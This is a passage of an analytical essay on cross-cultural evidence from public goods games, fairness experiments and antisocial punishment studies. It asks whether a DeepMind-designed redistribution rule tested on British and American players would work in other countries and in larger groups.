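Almost everyone in the UK and the US buys their food, so comparisons between industrial countries are more relevant to where the HCRM might work. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports on a two-person game played by 18,411 people in December 2018. Both players started with 10 units and chose how many to give to the other, who received double the amount. As in a public goods game, a player earns the most by keeping everything, but if both give everything, each ends with 20 units, compared with 10 if both keep everything. Players made 12 decisions, each with a different partner, and did not learn the results in between.

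On average, people gave 41 percent of their units. National averages ranged from 33.8 percent in Japan to 49.5 percent in Bolivia. The US came second with 48.3 percent, and the UK was 16th with 42.9 percent. China (35.8 percent) and India (36.9 percent) were near the bottom.

It is easy to read too much into the ranking, because giving varies far more among people in the same country than between countries. The 42 national averages have a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points. Differences between countries would account for a tenth or more of the variation in giving only if the standard deviation within a typical country were 11 points or less. It is normally much larger in games where some people give everything and others give nothing.

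The study's main subject was national parochialism, the tendency to give more to partners from one's own nation. It was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 nations. Its standard deviation was 1.25 within nations and 0.13 between them, so differences between nations accounted for only about 1 percent of the variance.

Romano and colleagues did find that overall giving differed more between culturally distant nations, and that people gave more in nations where it is easier to form new relationships. They had not planned these analyses in advance, and they tried many national characteristics.

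The samples also limit what we can conclude from the averages. Players came from online panels, and women made up only 24 percent of the Pakistani sample, although Romano and colleagues describe the samples as representative for age, gender and income. The average age was 29 in Pakistan, compared with 48 in Japan. Most players also made decisions about imaginary money. In Brazil, India and Poland, the researchers paid some players at random, and payment made no significant difference to how much people gave.

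A much larger body of evidence points to even smaller national differences. In *Cross-cultural variation in cooperation*, Spadaro, Graf and colleagues (2022) analysed 1,506 studies from 70 societies, using the Cooperation Databank, a collection of social dilemma experiments coded so that researchers can compare them. After adjusting for differences in study design, they found very little variation between societies, and none of the institutions, religions, values or ecological conditions they examined explained it. Design differences among hundreds of studies may have hidden modest national differences that Romano and colleagues could detect with a single procedure. Neither study found differences between industrial countries as large as the one between the Machiguenga and the people of Lamalera.

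In *Conditional cooperation on three continents*, Kocher, Cherry and colleagues (2008) tested people in the US, Austria and Japan. They found conditional cooperators in all three countries, but many more in the US. Two countries with the same average contribution could vote differently on a rule if their mix of players differed in this way.

### Dividing money after luck or merit

Anyone designing a redistribution rule also has to decide who deserves what. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on that question, with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version on 7 September 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's press release *Luck or merit?*.

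*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020), a set of draft slides, describes a module the researchers added to the 2018 Gallup World Poll, which surveys representative samples in each country. Two workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had done the same task, but one had earned $6 and the other nothing, with the amounts adjusted for each country's prices. A survey respondent, who had no stake in the outcome, then decided whether to change the division. The workers came from the same pool for every country, so Norwegians and Nigerians were judging the same kind of people.

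Each respondent made one real decision under one of three conditions, chosen at random:

| Condition | Why one worker had $6 | Divisions on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | A lottery | $6 and $0; $4.50 and $1.50; $3 and $3 |
| Merit | Better performance on the task | The same |
| Cost | A lottery | $6 and $0; $3.60 and $1.20; $2 and $2 |

With two workers, the Gini coefficient is the difference between their incomes divided by their total income. The divisions in each row therefore have coefficients of 1, 0.5 and 0.

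Comparing the luck and merit conditions gives an estimate of how many people in a country hold each of three views. Egalitarians think both kinds of inequality are unfair, so their share is the proportion who divide the money equally even in the merit condition. Libertarians accept both kinds, so their share is the proportion who leave some inequality in the luck condition. Meritocrats accept inequality from merit but not from luck. If 70 percent of respondents leave some inequality in the merit condition and 45 percent in the luck condition, meritocrats make up the difference, 25 percent. Because each person made only one decision, the method cannot identify which individuals were meritocrats. It also assumes that nobody accepts inequality from luck while rejecting it from merit.

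According to the slides, merit raised the average Gini by 0.26 across all 60 countries, while losing half of any money transferred raised it by only 0.05. People everywhere cared more about the source of the inequality than about the cost of reducing it.

The worldwide shares of the three views are less certain. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, a newspaper account of the 2025 working paper, reports about 50 percent meritocrats, 30 percent egalitarians and just under 20 percent libertarians. It also reports an average Gini of 0.366 after luck. Since the Gini for any one person's choice is at most 1, at least 36.6 percent of people must have left some inequality after luck. If 30 percent are egalitarians, at most about a third can be meritocrats under the definitions above, not 50 percent. The reported shares would fit if "libertarian" covered only people who left the lucky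 worker the full $6, and "meritocrat" covered everyone between them and the egalitarians.

### The UK and the US beside the rest

The draft slides rank the countries in each condition. Countries adjacent in rank often differ by less than the margin of error, so only large gaps in rank are very informative.

| | Inequality left after luck (1 = least) | Inequality left after merit (1 = least) | Difference merit made (1 = largest) |
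|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| UK | 14 | 35 | 14 |
| US | 28 | 57 | 11 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 | 58 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 60 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 59 |

Both countries that supplied the HCRM's players are in the quarter of countries where people's acceptance of inequality depended most on whether it came from merit or luck. Americans accepted much more inequality than most other people when it came from merit, but were close to the middle when it came from luck. People in Bangladesh accepted the least inequality from merit, while people in China accepted a great deal from either source.

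The share of meritocrats rises with national income. In their 2022 review, Almås and colleagues report a correlation of 0.62 and describe the share as quite small in China, India and many other low- and middle-income countries. They suggest that the prominence of meritocratic ideas in research may be "a Western phenomenon rather than a global one". However, merit made more difference in Egypt, Turkey and Jordan than in the US, and Germany and Spain ranked in the lower half of countries.

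### Whether China is really different

A person who leaves $6 with a lottery winner may think the result is fair, may be reluctant to interfere with other people's money, or both. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2023), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, tried to separate these explanations by changing the starting division. They asked students at elite universities in China and France to divide 12 pieces of money between two workers. The winner started with all 12 for half of the students, while for the rest the winner started with 7 and the loser with 5.

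The Chinese students kept the starting division more often than the French students in both versions, even though someone who wanted a large gap between winner and loser should have moved money to the winner when the division was 7 and 5. When Belguise and colleagues left out everyone who had kept the starting division, the remaining Chinese students did distinguish merit from luck. In the unequal version, they also redistributed about as much as their French counterparts. Students from farming and working-class families were the most likely to keep the starting division, and the researchers suggest that they had grown up with less sense that such decisions were theirs to make.

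Leaving out those students also removes anyone who sincerely believed that a lottery winner should keep the money. The version starting at 7 and 5 does not solve this, because someone who accepts the result of any fair procedure would leave that division alone too. Belguise and colleagues therefore added cases in which the workers had unequal opportunities. The Chinese students responded to these as much as the French students did, which they would not have done if they thought every outcome was fair. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that the 60-country ranking measures only beliefs about fairness, though it does not show how ordinary Chinese adults would respond.

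Survey answers give a different picture of China again. *Inequality acceptance in China* (Urban, 2025) reports a large comparison with Germany and the US in which Chinese people considered hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck. Their views on fairness resembled those of Americans. People may say that luck is an unfair reason to be rich and still leave a lucky stranger's winnings alone. The word "luck" may also mean different things in different cultures. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers behind the 60-country study, points out in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that some cultures don't believe in luck and hold that everything happens for a reason.

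Even a comparison of two Western countries can depend on the procedure. In an earlier experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, respondents could move any amount of money between the workers. Merit raised the average Gini by about 0.20 in the US and 0.15 in Norway. In the 60-country study, which offered only three divisions, merit made more difference in Norway than in the US.

This matters for an AI-designed rule because introducing it in a country would change existing arrangements. If people there avoid interfering with the status quo, a vote between two unfamiliar referees could overstate their willingness to replace a rule they already live under. DeepMind's players had no existing arrangement apart from ten tutorial rounds of equal sharing.

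### Differences within a country

National averages can also hide differences within a country. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, gave a similar task to 271 business students at Cornell, an elite American university. They ran it during compulsory classes, which reduces the risk that only unusually generous people took part. The students' choices left an average Gini of 0.43 when luck determined earnings and 0.62 when merit did, compared with about 0.36 and 0.56 for Americans in general. This gap between students and the general public was about a quarter to a third of the gap between the US and Scandinavia, depending on the condition.

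The students and the general public differed more in how they responded to the cost of redistribution. When the loser gained only 50 cents for each dollar taken from the winner, the average Gini of the splits the students chose rose by 0.20. Representative samples of Americans barely respond to such a cost. Over 90 percent of the students hoped to become managers, so a pay scheme that crowdworkers had voted for could be run by people who weigh its costs very differently.

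Lamba and Mace (2011), in *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations*, visited 16 villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of central India. How much people gave in a public goods game and how they shared out salt varied between the villages about as much as they had between whole societies in earlier studies. Researchers who sample only one or two villages from a small-scale society therefore can't tell a difference between cultures from a difference between villages. Age and the size of people's social networks accounted for some of the variation in the public goods game.

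That finding weakens the case for treating a country as the natural unit for testing a rule. Adjusting for age, income and sex would also not be enough to make one country's results usable in another. In the draft slides on the 60 countries, being a woman lowered the chosen Gini by 0.013, being one standard deviation older raised it by 0.015, and being rich made no significant difference. Weighting British and American votes to match India's ages and incomes would therefore remove almost none of the difference in fairness views.

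### A rule that pays by share of endowment

The HCRM largely follows the meritocratic view, which Almås and colleagues define in their 2022 review as accepting inequalities that come from choice and rejecting those that come from luck. It pays people for the fraction of their endowment they choose to give, not for having been lucky enough to receive a large one. The libertarian and strict egalitarian rules roughly fit the other two views.

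So researchers developed and tested a broadly meritocratic rule in two countries where people distinguish merit from luck unusually clearly. In India or China, more players might think that a head player who contributes 5 of 10 coins deserves more from the fund than a tail player who contributes all 4 of theirs. Some meritocrats could also think this, because merit in the 60-country study meant doing a task better, and the head player put more coins into the fund.

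Differences in fairness views may still have little direct effect on votes, because DeepMind's players voted mostly for the rule that paid them more. If a fifth of players voted on fairness and the rest on their own earnings, a drop in support for the HCRM from 75 to 40 percent among the fairness voters would lower its overall share of the vote against the libertarian rule by 7 points. The HCRM would still win, with 53.8 percent instead of 60.8. But the one-fifth is invented, and the true proportion could vary by country. Almås and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they had no single coherent study of how people in different countries trade fairness against self-interest.

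Contributions could matter more than principles, because the HCRM penalises anyone who gives less than about half. In the two-person game run by Romano and colleagues, Americans gave an average of 4.8 units out of 10 and Japanese players gave 3.4. People may give different amounts in a four-player game with repeated rounds, but if the national difference carried over, more Japanese than American players would start below the threshold. They might quickly learn to give more, as British and American players did, but they might also resent the penalty and vote for a gentler rule. The virtual players used in training can't show how Japanese players would respond, because they were trained on data from people in the UK and the US.

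People outside the game also disagree about how much of a person's wealth comes from luck. In the 60-country study, views about fairness and beliefs about the causes of inequality both helped explain attitudes to policy. Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, found in the US and five European countries that belief in the role of merit strongly predicted attitudes to taxes and transfers among meritocrats, but less strongly among others. Two countries with the same share of meritocrats could therefore disagree about a rule that ignores how much people started with. Where most meritocrats think the rich worked for their money, such a rule would seem to take away what people had earned.

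Retraining might address some of these differences. The HCMD-zero procedure is cheap enough to repeat in many countries, so the method might generalize even if the HCRM did not. Each country would get a rule fitted to its own population, provided the players recruited there were representative. Even then, the results from the Pahari Korwa villages suggest that a rule fitted to a national average could suit few of the communities living under it.

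## Punishment of people who cooperate

The HCRM penalises people who give little. When students in Zurich could punish one another, contributions rose, and hardly anyone paid to punish a person who had cooperated. In some other cities, students punished generous players about as harshly as free riders, and being able to punish did little or nothing to increase cooperation.

### The same game in sixteen cities

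*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports one experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. The students were similar in age, came from middle-class families and mostly did not know each other. They played in fixed, anonymous groups of four with 20 tokens each per round, for ten rounds without punishment and then ten with it. A player could assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three, and nobody learned who had punished them.

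This is very nearly the game DeepMind used. *Culture and cooperation* (Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni, 2010), a later analysis of the same data, gives a multiplier of 1.6 and an MPCR of 0.4, the same as in the DeepMind game when players with equal endowments share the fund equally. The group size and the blocks of ten rounds match too. The main differences are the participants, the size of the endowment and what happens to free riders.

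Herrmann and colleagues call punishment antisocial if the target gave at least as much as the punisher. The table lists the cities from the least antisocial punishment to the most, with average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| City | Given without punishment | Given with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| St Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
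| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Antisocial punishment varied widely across cities (P < 0.001), while the severity of punishment for free riders varied only slightly (P = 0.059). People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Among groups in the same city, each additional point of antisocial punishment that members assigned on average was associated with the group giving about 1.3 fewer tokens in later rounds.

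How much students in a city contributed without punishment was a poor guide to how well the punishment rule would work there. Students in Dnipropetrovsk gave more than students in Boston when nobody could punish, but far less when punishment was allowed. Students in Muscat gave twice as much as those in Melbourne without punishment, but much less with it.

### What a punishment point costs

Each token in the fund adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total earnings, and each punishment point reduces that total by four tokens. Three points therefore cancel the 12-token gain from a full contribution of 20 tokens.

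Suppose three players give 10 tokens each and the fourth gives 20. Two of the three then assign the generous player one point each.

| | Generous player | Each punisher | Remaining player | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four give 10 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 104 |
| One gives 20, nobody punishes | 20 | 30 | 30 | 110 |
| One gives 20 and receives two points | 14 | 29 | 30 | 102 |

The generous player's extra 10 tokens made the group 6 tokens richer, but two punishment points against that player left the group poorer than if everyone had given 10. The generous player also has a strong reason to give less next time.

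Punishing a free rider destroys just as much money, so it pays off only if the free rider gives more afterwards. Fu and Putterman, in *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, estimated this effect from the 16-city data, allowing for the tendency of the highest and lowest contributors to move towards the middle anyway. Each punishment point from someone who had given more raised a player's next contribution by 0.92 tokens in the eight cities with the least antisocial punishment, but by only 0.33 in the other eight. If the increase lasted, the group would take about seven rounds to recover the four tokens where antisocial punishment was rare, and about 20 rounds, twice the length of the game, where it was common.

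### Istanbul again

Everyone in the 16-city study played without punishment first, and in most cities they saw contributions fall. Gürdal, Torul and Yahşi (2025), in *The seeds of success*, suspected that this had distorted the results of the later rounds with punishment. They repeated the experiment at the same university in Istanbul with 120 students, half of whom played only with punishment and half only without it. This time punishment clearly raised contributions, from 6.1 tokens without it to 10.9 with it (P = 0.019).

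The students who played without punishment behaved much like those in the original study, and both gave 8.9 tokens in the first round. This makes it less likely that Istanbul's students had simply become more cooperative between the two studies. Gürdal and colleagues think the result would extend to Athens, Dnipropetrovsk, Samara, Minsk, Riyadh and Muscat, where groups in the original study likewise tended to stay at their starting level. Nobody has yet shown this by repeating the experiment there.

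Higher contributions did not increase the Istanbul students' earnings. The table compares earnings per round from both studies. The third column shows what the average player would have earned from the same contributions if nobody had assigned any points.

| | Earned without punishment | Earned with punishment | With punishment, if nobody had used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 25.6 | 27.9 | 30.8 |
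| Copenhagen | 26.9 | 27.7 | 30.6 |
| Istanbul, original study | 23.3 | 17.0 | 24.3 |
| Istanbul, repeated study | 23.6 | 19.4 | 26.5 |

Punishment cost the average player about 3 tokens a round in Boston and Copenhagen, and about 7 in Istanbul both times the study was run. Much of Istanbul's loss came from punishing free riders. In the repeated study, students punished players who gave less than they did about 52 percent of the time, and players who gave at least as much about 18 percent of the time. By the published averages, roughly a third of all punishment points were antisocial.

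The order of play also matters for the DeepMind game, which began with a tutorial under equal sharing. Koster and colleagues checked whether this caused bias, but only with British and American players. In Istanbul, groups that had first played ten rounds without punishment began the next stage by giving 33 percent of their endowment, while groups that had not played those rounds gave 46 percent. If a tutorial had the same effect in Istanbul, more players would start by giving well below the level at which the HCRM pays them almost nothing.

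### Civic norms, law and trust

Herrmann and colleagues used two national measures to explain the differences between cities. The first averages survey answers on whether tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging are ever justified, with higher scores for stronger disapproval. The second is an index of the rule of law, based on confidence in courts, police and contracts. The researchers estimated how each measure was related to the number of points players assigned, holding constant the players' contributions and backgrounds.

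| | Punishment of free riders | Antisocial punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger civic norms | 0.37 (P < 0.05) | −0.74 (P < 0.05) |
| Stronger rule of law | 0.07 (not significant) | −0.62 (P < 0.05) |

In countries where people disapprove more of cheating the public, students punished free riders more and cooperators less. The P-values overstate the strength of this evidence. The regression on antisocial punishment has 19,850 observations, but everyone in a country has the same scores for civic norms and the rule of law, and the 16 cities are in only 15 countries. The researchers allowed for similarities between players in the same group but not between groups in the same country. Cities such as Boston and Muscat also differ in many other ways that could affect how students punish.

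*Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) combined 83 results from 18 societies, with 7,361 participants, to test two opposing predictions about trust. Punishment might work best where people distrust each other, because they won't expect others to contribute without it. Or it might work best where trust is high, because people can rely on each other to punish the right targets.

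The results fit the second prediction better. On average, punishment raised contributions by 0.77 standard deviations, or 0.57 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished because they found no effect. The effect was larger in societies where more people say that most others can be trusted, even after the researchers controlled for differences in study design, wealth and democracy.

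The meta-analysis draws heavily on the 16-city study, so it is only partly independent evidence. Twelve of its 18 societies contributed a single result, and ten of those results came from that study. Trust alone explained 11 percent of the variation in effects, and some societies did not fit the pattern. Saudi Arabia, for example, scored higher on trust than Germany, yet punishment did not raise contributions in Riyadh. Turkey had the strongest civic norms of any society in the meta-analysis, so it fits the trust explanation much better than the norms explanation.

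### Why anyone would punish a cooperator

Revenge is the explanation with the most direct support. Across the 16 cities, players who were punished in one round assigned more antisocial punishment in the next, and the effect was highly significant in seven cities. Players couldn't see who had punished them, but a low contributor could make a good guess, because according to Fu and Putterman the punisher had given more than the low contributor about 90 percent of the time in the more cooperative cities and 75 percent of the time in the others. Revenge can't be the whole explanation, because Gürdal and colleagues recorded antisocial punishment in the first round of a game.

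The review *Punishment: one tool, many uses* points out that studies in which punishment helps cooperation usually prevent the target from retaliating. When Nikos Nikiforakis let British players punish their punishers in a 2008 experiment, they contributed less. Balliet and Van Lange list two effects from his fixed groups, 1.63 and 0.51 standard deviations, and the smaller is presumably the one with counter-punishment. In *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment*, Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis trace retaliation to the suspicion that a punisher has an ulterior motive. A player who punishes a free rider for the good of the group may therefore still start a feud.

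Low contributors may also resent generous people for making them look bad. If that were the main motive, the most generous players should receive the most punishment. Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, reanalysed the 16-city data and found that giving more did not attract more punishment in any city. In most cities, each additional token given reduced the punishment a player received, though there was no clear relationship in Riyadh and Muscat. But players who gave 1 to 9 tokens were more willing than those who gave 10 to 19 to punish someone who had given everything, so resentment may still play some part.

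*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* describes a two-person experiment in which making cooperation more common increased antisocial punishment. This is evidence against the related idea that people punish anyone who departs from what most of the group does, whether by giving too little or too much, because cooperators would then be punished less when cooperation is common. Across cities, by contrast, antisocial punishment is higher where cooperation is lower. This difference suggests that low cooperation in places like Athens may be a result of antisocial punishment and not its cause.

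Punishment can also be a form of rivalry, because the punisher gains two tokens on the target with every point. If rivalry is the motive, antisocial punishment should vanish when both sides lose the same amount. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) review the evidence in *Homo homini lupus?* and argue that the underlying aim is status. In a Swiss experiment, antisocial punishment did disappear when losses were equal. Among Dutch speakers, it fell from 28 percent of all punishments to around 20 percent, and it still made up 13 percent when punishing cost three times as much as it took away. Rivalry therefore explains only some antisocial punishment. It is clearest in games that encourage competition. In one such game, run by Paál and Bereczkei (2015) for *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, 80 people punished each other to improve their rank while contributions kept falling.

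Some punishment classed as antisocial may come from a dislike of inequality. A cooperator who pays to punish a free rider ends up poorer than an equally generous player who doesn't punish. *Inequality aversion and antisocial punishment* considers whether people punish these non-punishers to avoid falling behind them. The 16-city study counts punishing someone who gave the same amount as antisocial, whatever the reason. However, the differences between cities do not result from this choice of definition. Fu and Putterman counted only punishment of people who had given at least the group average, and their measure had a correlation of 0.93 with the original one across the cities.

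Suspicion of outsiders is the least tested explanation. In societies where people cooperate mainly within close networks of family and friends, students might see three anonymous strangers as outsiders and resent punishment from them more. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries that score as collectivist, but this is a correlation across the same few countries. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* argues, from experiments and simulations, that people spare those they regard as members of their own group. A direct test would put friends or classmates together in some groups and strangers in others, in several of these cities.

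Changes to the game can produce antisocial punishment without any difference in culture. In the online experiments in *The cost of noise*, antisocial punishment rose when the outcome of punishment was uncertain. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran two games in southern Europe. Antisocial punishment damaged cooperation in the standard game, but when the group's result depended on its lowest contribution, players punished less and the chance to punish made them better off. A city's place in the table therefore depends partly on the particular game used.

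### More rounds, and a choice of rules

Ten rounds may be too few for the gains from punishment to exceed its cost. In 2008, Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds in groups of three. Balliet and Van Lange put the effect of punishment on contributions at 0.71 standard deviations over 10 rounds and 1.95 over 50. Over 50 rounds, punishment also raised earnings, because players rarely needed to use it once everyone was contributing. But the players were in Britain, where antisocial punishment is rare. In a city where punished players barely change what they give, more rounds could just as well prolong the retaliation.

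People can also learn to prefer a group with sanctions. In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, 84 players chose repeatedly between a group whose members could punish and reward each other and one without sanctions. The group with sanctions grew larger and richer. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment in seven laboratories. The result met all their replication criteria in five laboratories and was weaker but in the same direction in the other two. They limit their conclusion to Europe. Players who disliked sanctions could leave the group that used them, which taxpayers usually can't do.

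Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, gave players a choice closer to the one the HCRM raises. Players could punish free riders themselves or pay in advance for a central punisher. Most chose the central punisher when it also penalised people who contributed to the fund but didn't pay for the punisher, even though they had to pay for it when there was nobody to punish.

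### Is costly punishment a laboratory product?

In *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012), the philosopher Francesco Guala questioned whether the punishment seen in these experiments is common outside the laboratory. He distinguished two readings of the experiments. On the narrow reading, they measure a psychological disposition, such as the willingness to pay to hurt a free rider. On the wide reading, they reproduce the mechanism that sustains cooperation in real communities. Guala accepted the narrow reading and found little support for the wide one. Anthropologists who study small egalitarian societies mostly describe gossip, ridicule and exclusion, which demand little of the people who use them. Communities that manage shared land or water tend to have institutions that coordinate punishment and reduce the burden on those who punish.

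Herbert Gintis and Ernst Fehr replied that costly punishment may be rare because people expect it and cooperate to avoid it, as in the later rounds of a successful game. They added that coordinated punishment still needs individuals who are willing to take part. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because the theory would then be consistent with both frequent and infrequent punishment.

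Field evidence supports parts of both positions. Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis had actors drop litter and block the escalator in an Athens metro station in 2012, and bystanders usually did not react. In a later experiment in Germany with Bettina Rockenbach, strangers sometimes rebuked a person who littered, but less often when they could refuse to help that person instead. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd found that communities of Turkana herders in East Africa punish men who desert or act like cowards on cattle raids. The punishment is severe, but the group decides on it together. Molho and colleagues (2024) warn that such case studies rarely allow direct comparisons between societies.

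Coordination can also develop in the laboratory. In Baum and Richerson's *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025), successive groups of ten students played a game in which punishment worked better the more players joined in. Players could write to each other and pass advice to the next group, and over these generations they learned to punish defectors together.

If Guala is right, we can learn little from the 16-city results about how often Athenians punish generous neighbours in daily life. The results may still show how people feel about strangers who give more than they do, or who penalise them for giving less. A new institution would have to deal with those feelings even if nobody had acted on them before.

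### When only the referee can punish

Players in the DeepMind game cannot take anything from each other, so antisocial punishment as described so far is impossible there. It is unclear whether the hostility behind it would also disappear. No published experiment appears to have tested an AI-designed redistribution rule in a city where antisocial punishment is common, so the arguments on both sides are inferences from the evidence above.

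There are good reasons to expect a central rule to avoid the problem. A player who feels wronged has nobody to take revenge on, since the referee applies the same formula to everyone. The HCRM also gives whatever it withholds from one player to the others, so the penalty destroys nothing and Istanbul's loss of 7 tokens a round could not occur. Because players earn more under the HCRM by contributing more, low contributors may learn to give more, leaving fewer differences to resent. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that modern states discourage revenge and reserve punishment for themselves partly because of the damage antisocial punishment does.

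Players who can't punish can still harm a generous player by voting. Suppose four players have 10 coins each, three of them give 3 and the fourth gives 10, so the fund holds 30.4 coins. Under equal sharing, each receives 7.6. If the HCRM paid the three low contributors nothing, the fourth player would receive the whole fund. By voting for equal sharing, the three could take 22.8 coins a round from the generous player and gain 7.6 each. Punishing that player by the same amount in the 16-city study would have cost the three a total of 7.6 coins. Hostile players could therefore profit from harming a cooperator, and nobody could tell from the votes whether they acted out of hostility or self-interest.

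The HCRM might even provoke more hostility toward generous players than equal sharing does. Under equal sharing, generous players earn less than free riders, so a free rider who punishes one is already ahead. Under the HCRM, generous players visibly earn more than free riders with the same endowment. If Sylwester and colleagues are right that antisocial punishment is a contest for status, free riders might then have more reason to punish them.

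Outside the game, people could also evade the rule or refuse to cooperate with it. The civic norms that predicted less antisocial punishment were norms against cheating on taxes, benefits and fares. The places where students punished cooperators most would therefore tend to be places where people are more tolerant of evading a central rule, with exceptions such as Turkey. Players in the DeepMind game can't hide their coins, so their votes provide no evidence about evasion. Where the rule of law is weak, people who expect officials to be biased may also see the referee's penalty as an attack by another player.

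A modest experiment could distinguish between some of these possibilities. Researchers could run the DeepMind game in Boston and Muscat and, in half the groups, let players pay to reduce each other's earnings after the referee has divided the fund. If players in Muscat didn't punish generous contributors, that would suggest that central sanctions remove the motive for doing so as well as the means. If they spent money to reduce what the HCRM had awarded those contributors, a vote in Boston would be a poor guide to how well the rule would work in Muscat.

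## From four players to many: group size, stakes, time and information

Every group that voted on the HCRM had four members. They played for half an hour with a few pounds at stake, and the redistribution mechanism received an exact record of how much each player had and contributed. A national tax covers millions of people, lasts for decades and depends heavily on what taxpayers choose to report. Experimenters have studied group size more than any of the other differences.

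### What one coin returns

When a fund is multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among four players, a player who puts in one coin gets 0.4 back. With a thousand players, that player gets back only 0.0016. The group gains 0.6 coins either way, but in the larger group the giver loses almost the entire coin.

An experimenter who makes the group bigger has to choose whether to keep the multiplier or the return to the giver (the MPCR) fixed. The two choices produce very different games, as the table shows for players with 10 coins each.

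| Players | Multiplier | Giver's return on one coin | Each player ends with if all give everything | Full contributors needed for them to do at least as well as if nobody gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 16 | 3 |
| 1,000, same multiplier | 1.6 | 0.0016 | 16 | 625 |
| 1,000, same return | 400 | 0.4 | 4,000 | 3 |

Keeping the return at 0.4 among a thousand players means multiplying the fund by 400. That makes sense for a radio broadcast, where an extra listener takes nothing from the others, but little sense for money, because a redistribution rule can't pay the same coin to two people. The second row is therefore closer to a tax than the third is.

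*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) found that groups of ten free rode more than groups of four when each member's return from a contribution fell as the group grew, but gave at least as much when that return stayed the same.

### When the return stays the same

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100, with 1,908 students and ten rounds per game. At a return of 0.30, these larger groups gave a bigger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10, but at 0.75 group size made no visible difference.

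Most of these games ran over several weeks, and students played for up to three points on their course grade. The software recorded a contribution of zero for anyone who didn't log on. In the groups of four with a return of 0.30, these absences reached 60 percent in later rounds, against around 40 percent in groups of 100, so attendance could explain some of the difference. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because earlier groups of 4 and 10 that played for cash in a single sitting gave about as much as those playing for grades, and three groups of 40 that also played for cash in a single sitting gave even more.

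Later experiments with a fixed return also found that larger groups were more generous. Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016), in *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, recruited 1,110 people from the general population and put them in groups of 10, 40 or 100. Efficiency rose by 6 percent when the group was made four times larger and by 10 percent when it was made ten times larger. The increase came from contributors giving more.

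Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, found a bigger difference among MTurk workers who each had 10 cents and made one decision. With a return of 0.5, people gave an average of 3.9 cents in groups of four and 6.9 cents in groups of 40, and the share who gave nothing fell from 48 to 21 percent.

Isaac and colleagues offer two reasons why a larger group might give more. First, it has more to gain. Each student had tokens worth a total of 50 cents per round. At a return of 0.30, four players who all gave everything would each be 10 cents better off than if nobody gave, but a hundred players would each be $14.50 better off. Second, giving is less risky in a larger group. In a group of four, a player who gives ends up worse off than if nobody had given, unless the others each give an average of at least 0.78 tokens for every token that player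 gives. In a group of 100, they need to give only 0.02.

Both reasons depend on the fund becoming more productive as the group grows. Barcelo and Capraro's multiplier was 2 for groups of four and 20 for groups of 40. They also ran a game in which paying 10 cents created 30 cents for the other players to share, however many there were. In that game, 41 percent of people cooperated in pairs and 26 percent in groups of 11 (P = 0.04). They conclude that size by itself reduces cooperation, and that larger groups may cooperate more only if there is more to gain or less to lose.

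Some real goods fall between these cases because their benefits level off. Once a nature reserve has enough wardens, another adds little. Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, found that medium-sized groups cooperated most in a game of this kind.

### When the return falls

Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, started with four players and a multiplier of 1.6, the same numbers DeepMind's study used. They then enlarged the group in both ways. Each of the 820 MTurk workers had 20 tokens and made one decision. The table shows how many tokens they gave.

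| Players | Multiplier held at 1.6 | Return held at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 11.0 | 14.1 |
| 40 | 12.7 | 13.2 |

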